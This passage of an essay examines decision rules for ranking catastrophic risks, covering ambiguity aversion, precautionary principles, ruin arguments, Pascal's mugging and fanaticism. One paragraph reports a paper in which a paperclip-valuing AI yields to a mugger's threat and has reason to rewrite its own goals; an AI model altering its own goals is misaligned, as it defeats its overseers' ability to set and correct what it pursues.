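Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that the common choices look reasonable only because each of Ellsberg's bets is a single decision. Following Gilboa and Schmeidler, they test whether choices are rational by asking whether people would still stand by them after seeing what follows from them. They therefore add a second step, in which the bettor learns something and chooses again.

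Suppose a bettor wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and can name red or black as a second winning colour. Before the draw, a maxmin bettor names black, because black and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. Now suppose someone looks at the ball first and announces that it isn't yellow. The chance of red is then between 1/3 (if all 60 of the unknown balls are black) and 1 (if none are), and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The bettor now names red, because its lowest possible chance is 1/3 and black's is 0.

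The bettor's plan has changed, even though the news was accurate and they knew it might come. Before the draw, they value the bet with black at $67 and the bet with red at only $33, yet they would choose red after the news. A bettor who foresees this switch would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. One who doesn't foresee it can lose money for certain. If they can either take bet III for free or pay $1 to name a colour after the news, they pay the dollar, intending to name black. They then name red and end up with bet III minus a dollar.

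Some economists have tried to prevent such switches by changing the rule for updating beliefs. In one proposal, the bettor discards any probabilities that would upset the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes beliefs depend on past spending. A bettor with no prize on yellow prefers red to black, both at the start and after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. A second bettor, who has paid $30 to win on yellow as well, prefers black both times. After the news, the two have the same information and face the same choice, and differ only in what they have already spent.

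In reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, argues that a theory can have any two of three features in full:

- It allows every attitude to ambiguity.
- It judges each choice only by what can still happen.
- It ensures that people carry out their original plans.

Expected utility has the second and third. Siniscalchi gives up the third and lets people anticipate their own changes of mind. On this account, the bettor refuses the news because hearing it would change how they act, not because they object to information itself. Siniscalchi compares this to a smoker throwing away cigarettes. If the bettor could commit to black in advance, the news would do no harm, because they could ignore it. In another version of the example, the news lets the bettor reach a better bet, so it has positive value if they can commit.

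Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated that comparison. They say a smoker can't reason a craving away, but people can change the way they handle uncertainty if they dislike its results. Siniscalchi sees no objective difference between the two cases, and says that someone who has thought the preference over and kept it has nothing to be ashamed of. His reply shows that the behaviour is coherent, but it doesn't remove the cost of commitment, which a bettor with ordinary probabilities would never need to pay.

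How much this matters for ranking risks depends on the kind of news. In the urn, the ambiguity about black and the ambiguity about yellow offset each other. Ruling out yellow removes that offset, so the chance of red goes from exactly 1/3 to anything between 1/3 and 1. Learning only whether the ball is red causes no reversal. Research that narrows the range for D reduces ambiguity, so the urn example gives little reason to expect ambiguity-averse governments to refuse it. They could still have trouble with findings that make a familiar risk less predictable.

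Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a sensible habit. In everyday life, the person offering a bet often knows more or can influence the odds, so unclear odds are a reason for caution in a way they aren't in a fair experiment. If so, aversion to ambiguity makes sense when the threat is a hostile state that hides its weapons, but not when it is a supervolcano.

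Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend the maxmin rule differently, by asking whether it is rational to invent a probability. In their example, a government must decide whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and the best decision at 90% differs from the best at 20%. Picking 90% would satisfy Savage's axioms, but nobody could justify the war on that basis. The government can instead stay with a default, such as peace, or use a worst-case analysis. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the sure-thing principle is very appealing and that the maxmin rule violates it. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice, because consistent beliefs and well-supported beliefs are both part of rationality and can conflict.

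This is a good argument against false precision, and it applies to any ranking that gives extinction from AI a single exact probability. But the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single figure. In the example, it matters a great deal whether D's upper probability is 1.9% or 2.1%, and a ranker who can't justify a best estimate may not be able to justify that limit either. The defence works best where evidence supports the range itself, as when several tested models produce different estimates.

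### When the effect of an action is unknown

The same aversion can produce the opposite priorities when people rank actions instead of risks. Buchak compares a proven aid programme with what she calls "existential insurance", which lowers the chance of a very bad event. In her example, the event has a utility of −100. The aid adds one unit of expected utility for certain. The insurance lowers the event's probability by one percentage point on the best estimate, so it also adds one unit. But suppose the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to two points. Someone who puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case values the insurance at

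0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5,

and chooses the aid. Risk aversion in Buchak's sense has the opposite effect when the probabilities are known, because the insurance improves the worst outcomes. For someone who is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the choice depends on which aversion is stronger.

Whether ambiguity aversion favours proven aid also depends on what is ambiguous. Suppose a government can either prevent two million of A's expected deaths for certain or work to make D less likely, where D's probability is still between 0.01% and 5%. The table compares two versions of the work on D. In the first, the work is known to cut D's probability by 1% of its value. In the second, the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 2% of its value.

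| Action | Expected deaths prevented | Fall in the highest expected toll of A and D together |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to A's victims | 2 million | 2 million |
| Work on D, known effect | 8,000 to 4 million | 4 million |
| Work on D, unknown effect | 0 to 8 million | 0 |

If the effect is unknown, the aid ranks first in both columns. If the effect is known and only D's probability is ambiguous, the choice depends on the column. A government that applies the maxmin rule to its own achievements compares preventing 8,000 deaths with preventing two million and chooses the aid. One that applies it to the state of the world chooses the work on D, because that work does the most good when D is most dangerous.

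In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, which can differ from a desire to make a difference oneself. On that view, the last column is the right one to use. The case for working on D then depends on how well people know the effect of the work, and a wide range of estimates for D's probability is no reason to avoid the work. For many proposed interventions against extreme risks, both the probability of the risk and the effect of the work are ambiguous.

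Buchak also shows that ambiguity aversion can be a reason to divide money between programmes. Suppose each of two programmes would prevent four million deaths if the scientific theory behind it is right, and exactly one of the two theories is right. If each theory's probability of being right could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, spending everything on one programme would prevent between one and three million deaths in expectation. If half the money prevents half as many deaths, dividing it equally would prevent two million whatever the true probabilities are. Dividing the money doesn't help in this way when the two probabilities are unrelated, because both could then be at their lowest together.

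A more permissive approach, called *maximality*, rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. The aid and the work on D would both be acceptable, since each does better under some of the probabilities. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule threatens many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed. An action's indirect effects may matter far more than its direct ones, and nobody can predict them, so few actions do better than the alternatives under every probability. The rule would still rank some risks. A's lowest expected toll, 140 million, is above the highest for B or C, so A ranks above both whichever probabilities are right. D's range overlaps with all three, so the rule can't rank it against any of them.

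## When precaution justifies acting on the worst case

The rules for unknown probabilities still need a range of probabilities. Under the *precautionary principle*, which has shaped environmental law since the 1990s, governments should act against some dangers before anyone can estimate that range. The principle seems to justify worst-case thinking directly, but its versions range from the mildest, which few people would dispute, to the strictest, which would rule out much modern technology.

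### Weak, strong and catastrophe-specific versions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a general form of the precautionary principle, due to the economist Alan Randall. If an activity poses a serious enough threat, and the evidence for that threat is strong enough, the response must have at least a certain strength. Versions of the principle differ in where they set these three thresholds.

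A well-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. A strong version came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, attended by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Other versions apply only to catastrophes, including a very strict one that Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*.

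| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence required | Response demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (weak) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread (strong) | Any threat to health or the environment | Less than full proof of cause and effect | Take precautions; supporters of the activity bear the burden of proof |
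| Taleb and colleagues (catastrophe-specific) | Irreversible ruin of a whole system | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Don't go ahead |

The Rio version is compatible with ranking by expected harm, which never required certainty. It still has some force, because governments have often treated missing proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos. The versions differ on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous to study them. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the weak version forbids ignoring the dangers just because they are uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily rule the experiments out. The Wingspread version would put the burden on the researchers to show that the work is safe.

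### Ruin and repeated exposure

Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local, recoverable harms but fails for *ruin*, a loss from which the whole system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost everything can't win it back, and an extinct species does not return. Mathematicians call a state like this an *absorbing barrier* because a process that reaches it stops there.

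If an activity has a probability *r* of causing ruin each year, the chance that it does so within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the annual risk of ruin, *r*, is 0.1%, the chance of ruin is 9.5% over 100 years, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. For any constant *r* above zero, the chance approaches 100% over time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat every genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

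Small risks do add up when they are repeated, and people who accept them one at a time easily overlook this. But accounting for it doesn't require a worst-case rule. A 0.1% annual chance of eight billion deaths means eight million expected deaths in the first year. Over a century, with a constant population, the chance rises to about 9.5% and the expected toll to about 762 million. (Adding eight million a hundred times gives 800 million, which is slightly too high because humanity can only die out once.) An analyst who calculates expected harm over the whole period avoids the mistake that Taleb and colleagues warn against, which is rounding 0.1% down to nothing every year.

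The conclusion that ruin is inevitable also assumes that the yearly risk never falls towards zero. If it starts at 0.1% and drops by a tenth each year, the total chance of ruin stays below 1% however long humanity lasts. Giving up the activity would still leave natural extinction risk, which at its upper limit of one in 870,000 a year would also add up to near-certain ruin over a long enough time. Over 1,000 years, that natural risk comes to about 0.1%, against 63% for the activity if its risk stays at 0.1% a year, and this difference makes the activity look unacceptable.

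Maximising expected value can still lead to near-certain ruin when the possible gains have no limit. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, and bets everything in each round. Expected wealth rises by 20% a round, so after ten rounds it is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A gambler who maximised expected wealth would still never stop betting. Here the ruin argument is a good reason not to maximise a quantity that can grow without limit. The argument is less important where extra gains eventually matter little, because a chance of losing everything then outweighs them in an ordinary expected-value calculation too.

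Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. As with Weitzman's theorem, every such risk counts as equally bad. The premise is also doubtful. Extinction is permanent, but the future it takes away is finite if humanity would have died out eventually. Elsewhere in the same text, Taleb and colleagues defend strong reactions to small risks because probability and consequence "should be multiplied together", which is how expected harm is calculated.

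Doubts about a model usually raise the estimated chance of ruin, though people often treat them as a reason to relax. Suppose that warming above 6°C would be ruinous and that the best estimate is 3°C. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of ruin is about 0.13%, but with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, it is about 2.3%. Someone who distrusts climate models therefore has more reason to worry about extreme warming, provided that the distrust doesn't also lower their best estimate.

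Taleb and colleagues also propose asking whether harm could spread through the whole system, which an analyst can sometimes judge without knowing any probabilities. They used this test to exclude small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents stay local, from their precautionary rule and to include genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which nearly everyone eats. But harm can spread everywhere without destroying everything, and they never explain how a modified crop would end human life. They consider such an explanation unnecessary, but if the rule doesn't require one, it would apply to almost any widely used technology.

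### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Others have built a precautionary principle on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the maxmin rule for ambiguity, it uses no probabilities. Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 units of benefit, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of eight units to avoid a possible loss of one.

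The political philosopher John Rawls therefore recommended it only in special circumstances, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these into conditions for precaution:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). With option A, you either win $100 or get shot. With option B, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the probabilities would choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

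The four global risks meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Risk | No reliable probabilities | Little to gain by taking the risk | Unacceptable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | No, if precaution means stopping AI | Yes |
| Climate change | Partly | Disputed | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes for engineered pathogens, partly for natural ones | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Largely | Disputed | Yes |

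All four could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people or more, so the last condition does not separate them. The first condition separates them somewhat, because natural pandemics have a long record while estimates for AI rest on judgement. Climate change lies in between. Gardiner argued that the complexity of the climate made the size and timing of the damage unpredictable, and research has since narrowed the range of estimates for warming more than for damage. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, explains that economists infer the damage from extreme warming from the effects of much smaller changes. One of the most advanced studies he describes compared countries' output in warm and cool years between 1960 and 2010, which is weak evidence about a world six degrees hotter.

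Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. Gardiner thought climate change met it, because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein replies that eliminating the worst case would require enormous immediate spending, raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income, and eliminating every pandemic risk might keep people at home indefinitely. For nuclear war, whether the condition is met depends on whether nuclear weapons prevent large conventional wars. A government that believes they do will think it has a lot to lose by giving them up.

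These examples also show that the condition applies to particular measures, not to whole hazards. Better communication between nuclear powers requires little sacrifice and could meet it, while one country disarming alone might not. Stopping a single dangerous experiment is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping everyone at home. So whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends on which precaution is under discussion.

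A moral argument might justify precaution even when it is expensive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares two mistakes in climate policy. One is "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions they didn't need. The other is "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no precautions and later generations can barely survive. If justice requires us to make the worst-off people as well off as possible, and future people count equally, avoiding the second mistake takes priority however unlikely it is. The argument is persuasive when rich countries pay, but it weakens if precaution itself pushes people into severe poverty, because the harm is then more than wasted money.

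### When exact probabilities don't matter

One criticism of Gardiner's principle is that it is trivial. If a precaution costs next to nothing, of course we should take it. A comparison with expected harm shows how much truth there is in this. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, and its cost is as bad as 80,000 deaths. It lowers expected harm if the probability of the catastrophe is above

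80,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 100,000.

If the break-even probability is below 0.1%, a government that can't tell whether the worst case has a probability of 0.1% or 5% can still be confident that the precaution is worthwhile. It doesn't need maximin or an exact probability. If the precaution would do as much harm as 80 million deaths, the break-even probability rises to 1%, and the government's uncertainty matters. But Gardiner's second condition fails in this case, so his principle doesn't apply. When it does apply, it usually leads to the same choice as minimizing expected harm.

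The philosopher Greg Bognar drew a similar conclusion, arguing that treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility can produce Gardiner's results. Defenders of precaution answer that these equal probabilities are invented and create an illusion of knowledge. The break-even calculation avoids that objection because it needs only a lower limit on the probability. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also relies on such a limit, since, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

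Unknown probabilities may not be the best basis for precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis than aversion to ambiguity (unknown probabilities). *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, arguing that several distinct navigational practices fit people's intuitions better.

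### Sunstein's objection and his defence of maximin

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of strong precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he wrote that universal precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". Banning a new drug, for example, might prevent deaths from side effects but leave patients to die of the disease. If the possibility of harm is enough to forbid an option, the principle forbids both the drug and the ban.

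Taleb and colleagues answer that critics confuse personal risks with collective ones. Crossing the road could kill one person, but the harm wouldn't spread to everyone else. Defenders of other versions of the precautionary principle say that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, because most versions apply only to serious threats. They add that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal.

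Limiting the principle to catastrophes makes such conflicts rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could prevent catastrophic warming or cause an unforeseen disaster. AI might cause a catastrophe or help to prevent one, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. Taleb and colleagues would settle many such cases by removing the source of a danger instead of adding a new intervention, which favours cutting emissions over geoengineering. This approach helps less once the danger no longer depends on an activity that people can stop.

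The philosopher Daniel Steel has a more general solution, which he calls *proportionality*. The version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also forbid it, and we should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. To apply this, Steel sets a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle stops contradicting itself. For example, the principle forbids both geoengineering and doing without it if merely possible disasters count, but it may forbid only one of them if disasters must have a known scientific mechanism. This avoids paralysis by comparing how well supported the threats are, which roughly reintroduces likelihood.

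Although Sunstein criticises maximin, his book *Laws of Fear* described it as appealing when probabilities are unknown, especially for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive under four conditions. Under the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours eliminating it. The third is a fat tail. Only the fourth, in which nobody can assign probabilities, clearly calls for a rule other than expected harm.

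In his 2024 essay, Sunstein considers how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much a government would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option leads to a result between −5 and 10, and another to a result between −6 and 15. Under maximin, the government chooses the first. Sunstein would agree if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor loss. By the same reasoning, a technology that could bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million should probably go ahead, even if the probabilities are unknown. He thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probabilities are completely unknown, the possible harm is catastrophic, and waiting for more evidence would be unwise. He accepts that governments will sometimes take too many such measures.

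### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precaution conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, sets out the version of the principle at issue. Under this version, if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and the chance isn't negligible, we should prefer the other. Peterson added a trade-off condition, which is that an improvement in ordinary outcomes can exactly make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. The principle and this condition are inconsistent, given technical assumptions about how people rank options.

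An invented series of policies shows how the conflict arises. Suppose an increase of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe counts as "sufficiently more likely". Policy 1 has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Policy 2 has a 1.1% chance, but brings enough extra benefits to be at least as good overall. Policy 3 has a 1.2% chance and further benefits, and so on up to policy 11, with a 2% chance. If each policy is at least as good as the one before it, policy 11 must be at least as good as policy 1. But its chance of catastrophe is one percentage point higher, so policy 1 is better under the precautionary principle.

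Steel rejects the trade-off condition because precaution is for cases in which people can only sort outcomes into rough classes such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence into classes such as "strong" and "minimal". He sees no principled way to say how much extra evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly offset some extra evidence of a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to Peterson's wording, but Stefánsson shows that the proof doesn't require an exact offset. The conflict remains if a benefit can be at least enough to make up for the added danger.

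Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, disputes three of Peterson's premises: his treatment of uncertainty, his trade-off condition and his statement of the precautionary principle. Boyer argues, among other things, that catastrophes and ordinary benefits may have no common measure of value. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers with a more general proof against the principle. The proof holds even if some outcomes cannot be compared in likelihood or value. It requires only one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is acceptable, because the principle always rules out the more dangerous option.

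Defenders of precaution can still deny that there are any exceptions, but that position is hard to hold. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it could reduce road deaths and make diagnoses more accurate. Steel has told Stefánsson that he reads the results as identifying which principles a defender of precaution must reject, not as a refutation.

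The proof shows that a precautionary rule can't both forbid every significant increase in catastrophic risk and permit trade-offs. This is less of a problem for Gardiner's version, which applies only when there is little to gain from taking the risk and so doesn't cover cases where large benefits compete with danger. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson himself suggested keeping precaution as a rule about what to believe, under which regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. That may suit a decision about one chemical, but it would distort a ranking, because it raises the estimates most for the hazards with the weakest evidence.

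### Several dangers that all qualify

Even a consistent precautionary principle only determines when a danger calls for action, not which of several dangers should come first. If the trigger is a possible toll of at least a billion deaths, the invented risks C and D both qualify, and the principle gives no weight to C being ten times as likely. A doesn't qualify, although it is certain to kill at least 100 million people.

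Maximin compares options by their worst possible outcomes. If two hazards could each kill everyone, removing only one leaves the worst possible outcome unchanged, so by this measure there is no progress until both are removed.

Sunstein describes a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, along with as many others that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Every hazard is expensive to remove. If the society follows maximin, it must spend heavily on each catastrophic hazard, and it may run out of money after the first, with nothing left for the disasters it knew were likely. Steel's requirement to choose the cheapest precaution doesn't solve this, because it compares ways of dealing with a given threat and doesn't rank one threat against another.

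Supporters of the ruin argument could extend it to rank hazards. Someone who wants humanity to survive as long as possible should start with the hazard that contributes most to the total chance of ruin. By the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100, AI accounts for about four fifths of the combined risk from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. But this order comes entirely from the probabilities, so it is a ranking by exceedance probability. Treating every risk of ruin as inevitable would remove the differences in probability that the ranking depends on.

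Stewart suggests using trade-offs first and precaution second. A decision-maker keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then picks the most cautious of them. Suppose a government can remove only one of the four invented risks, with the ranges used earlier. B and C drop out because A's expected toll is higher than theirs whichever probabilities are right. D's expected toll could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 400 million, so D stays in alongside A. The more cautious choice is then D, because removing it leaves the lower total if the worst probabilities are correct. If better evidence brought D's highest expected toll below A's lowest, 140 million, D would drop out too, leaving only A.

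## When the probability is very small

Most of the objections to worst-case rules so far have been that they ignore how unlikely a disaster is. Expected harm takes this into account, but if harm has no upper limit, it can still rank an almost impossible hazard first, because a large enough harm can offset any improbability.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists. A believer who is right gains heaven, while one who is wrong loses only some time and effort. If heaven is infinitely good, any chance of it above zero has infinite expected value, so the argument works however unlikely God's existence is. It works equally well for a rival god who rewards the opposite behaviour, which is one reason few people accept it.

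The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's wager without infinities in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009, in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie. But if he gives it a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value whenever the reward is worth more than a quadrillion wallets.

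*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a mugger who threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless an AI that values only paperclips hands over a few resources. The AI might give in even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real. It would also have a reason to change its own goals so that such threats stopped working.

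Pascal can reply that bigger promises are less believable. If his probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. That is a sensible habit with strangers, but it is hard to apply without exception. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10<sup>100</sup> lives and Pascal gives this a chance below one in 10<sup>100</sup>. If the mugger then opened a portal in the air and led him through it to the people in danger, Pascal would still have to think a hallucination far more likely. Most people would eventually believe what they saw, so their original probability, though tiny, must have been higher than one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

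### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it prefers any nonzero chance of a large enough good to any modest good that is guaranteed. Applied to harms, such a rule ranks any nonzero chance of a large enough disaster as worse than any guaranteed harm. Expected value is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. A good with probability *p* outweighs a guaranteed good worth *v* if it is worth more than *v*/*p*, and without a limit there is always a good that large.

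A ranking that counts only the deaths of living people cannot be fanatical, because it can never count more than about eight billion deaths. Counting future lives removes that limit. The lowest published estimate of the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth is one in 50 million, which amounts to 160 expected deaths among people alive today. If extinction also prevents 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the expected loss is 200 million lives, which puts the collider above A. If it prevents 10<sup>58</sup> simulated minds from existing, a chance of one in 10<sup>49</sup> is enough to put the collider above A.

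The same thing happens when people are unsure which ethical theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) considers an agent that gives only 1% credence to a theory under which its options score −10,000 and −1,000. Those scores are so large that they determine the agent's choice. An unlikely theory can have this effect under both expected value and maximin. Choosing the option with the highest median score prevents it completely, but has a serious drawback when the options are hazards. The median toll of B, C and D is zero, so a ranking by medians would give all three no weight.

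### The devil's deals

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it seems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability |
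|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every swap looks like a good one, but whoever makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The puzzle doesn't depend on these numbers, or on years of life. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with some good that is certain.
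2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the good can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. Repeat the exchange. A finite number of slight falls leads from 100% to any probability above zero.
4. If each deal is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last deal is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts all four steps *reckless*, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who denies the second step is *timid*, meaning that at some point no gain, however large, would persuade them to accept a slightly lower probability. The remaining option is to deny transitivity and say that each deal is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set it aside. Its usual drawback is that a person with such preferences can pay for one swap after another and end up back where they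 started.

The argument also applies to harms. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, a 99.8% chance of a hundred seems worse again, and so on. If only living people count, the death toll exceeds the world's population after ten tenfold increases, when the probability is still 99%, so the sequence ends long before the probabilities become tiny. Anyone who also counts future lives or future suffering has no such limit and must choose one of the three positions. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible for harms, because another year of misery doesn't seem less bad after many years of it.

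Timidity about goods has strange results too. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life come so close to the highest possible value that extra years add almost nothing. A coin toss then decides between two outcomes in each of these options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second | 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

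The timid choice is the first option, which gives up an even chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

### Wilkinson's defence

Few philosophers defended fanaticism for its own sake before Hayden Wilkinson did so in 2022. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would spend it on bed nets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would spend it on speculative research into running minds on an exotic form of matter that might be common in the far future. If the research succeeds, arbitrarily many happy lives could follow, so it has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications.

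His last argument uses facts that the donor can't change, such as how well people lived in ancient India. Suppose the donor cares about the total value of the world, including its past, and is very unsure how good that past was. With the right kind of uncertainty, the research can have a better chance than the bed nets of reaching any given total, high or low, which is a very good reason to choose it. Yet a donor who rejects fanaticism would choose the bed nets after learning how the ancient Indians had lived, whatever the answer was. Before learning it, they would fund the research even though any answer would make them switch to the bed nets.

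That would be odd, but the argument assumes that adding the same fixed amount of value to both options never changes which is better. That assumption can fail if value has an upper limit. The donor then avoids the contradiction, but which charity they should support today depends on the welfare of people in ancient India. Wilkinson considers this an objection to upper limits.

Fanatics have a similar problem. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The player wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one unit to the average, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for one such game and, after seeing the prize, can pay a small fee to exchange it for a ticket to a second game. The fanatic will pay whatever the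 first prize is. So they know in advance that they will end up with the same kind of ticket they started with, minus the fee. Beckstead and Thomas show that a game of this kind is possible under every reckless theory, not only under expected value. They also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

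*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) draws a different lesson from the devil's deals, arguing that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge and that people can put it aside without being irrational. That may be enough for a person offered such a deal, but a government that has to rank hazards still needs some method. If it drops the formula whenever it dislikes the answer, it can justify any ranking it wants.

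### A limit on how bad things can get

The standard response in decision theory is to put an upper limit on utility, as some economists do to keep the expected loss from climate change finite. In a ranking of hazards, a limit on harm sets a probability below which extinction ranks lower than A. But the ranker has to choose the limit, and with a limit of 10<sup>16</sup> deaths the collider still ranks above A.

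*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that a limit adopted to prevent fanatical choices can still lead to them when the choice is between small changes in probability. Suppose humanity will probably survive and have a future close to the best possible. Saving one more life then adds almost no value, because the world is already near the limit. Avoiding extinction still matters enormously, so even a tiny reduction in a small extinction risk can outweigh saving a life for certain.

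### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A more direct response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it under the name *Nicolausian discounting*. If Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a million, he gives the mugger nothing.

The difficulty is that the size of a probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities. D's 0.1% chance is a thousand times the threshold. But if D could happen in 2,000 equally likely ways, each has a chance of one in two million, and a government that checks them one at a time will ignore them all. If the 0.1% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of D on any given day is about one in 27 million, so a government that decides day by day will also ignore it.

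Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one and compares the total with the threshold, so the 2,000 ways for D to happen count together. The rule sets aside the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, up to a set probability, and uses them only to break ties. It is the reverse of a worst-case ranking, which depends mainly on the outcomes that tail discounting sets aside.

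The rule also makes value change abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that falls just below the threshold is worth less than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one. Nor does the rule discount small *changes* to a large risk. If the chance of extinction is 3%, well above the threshold, the rule still gives full weight to lowering it by one in a billion. Petra Kosonen, who has studied several versions of the idea, has made similar criticisms.

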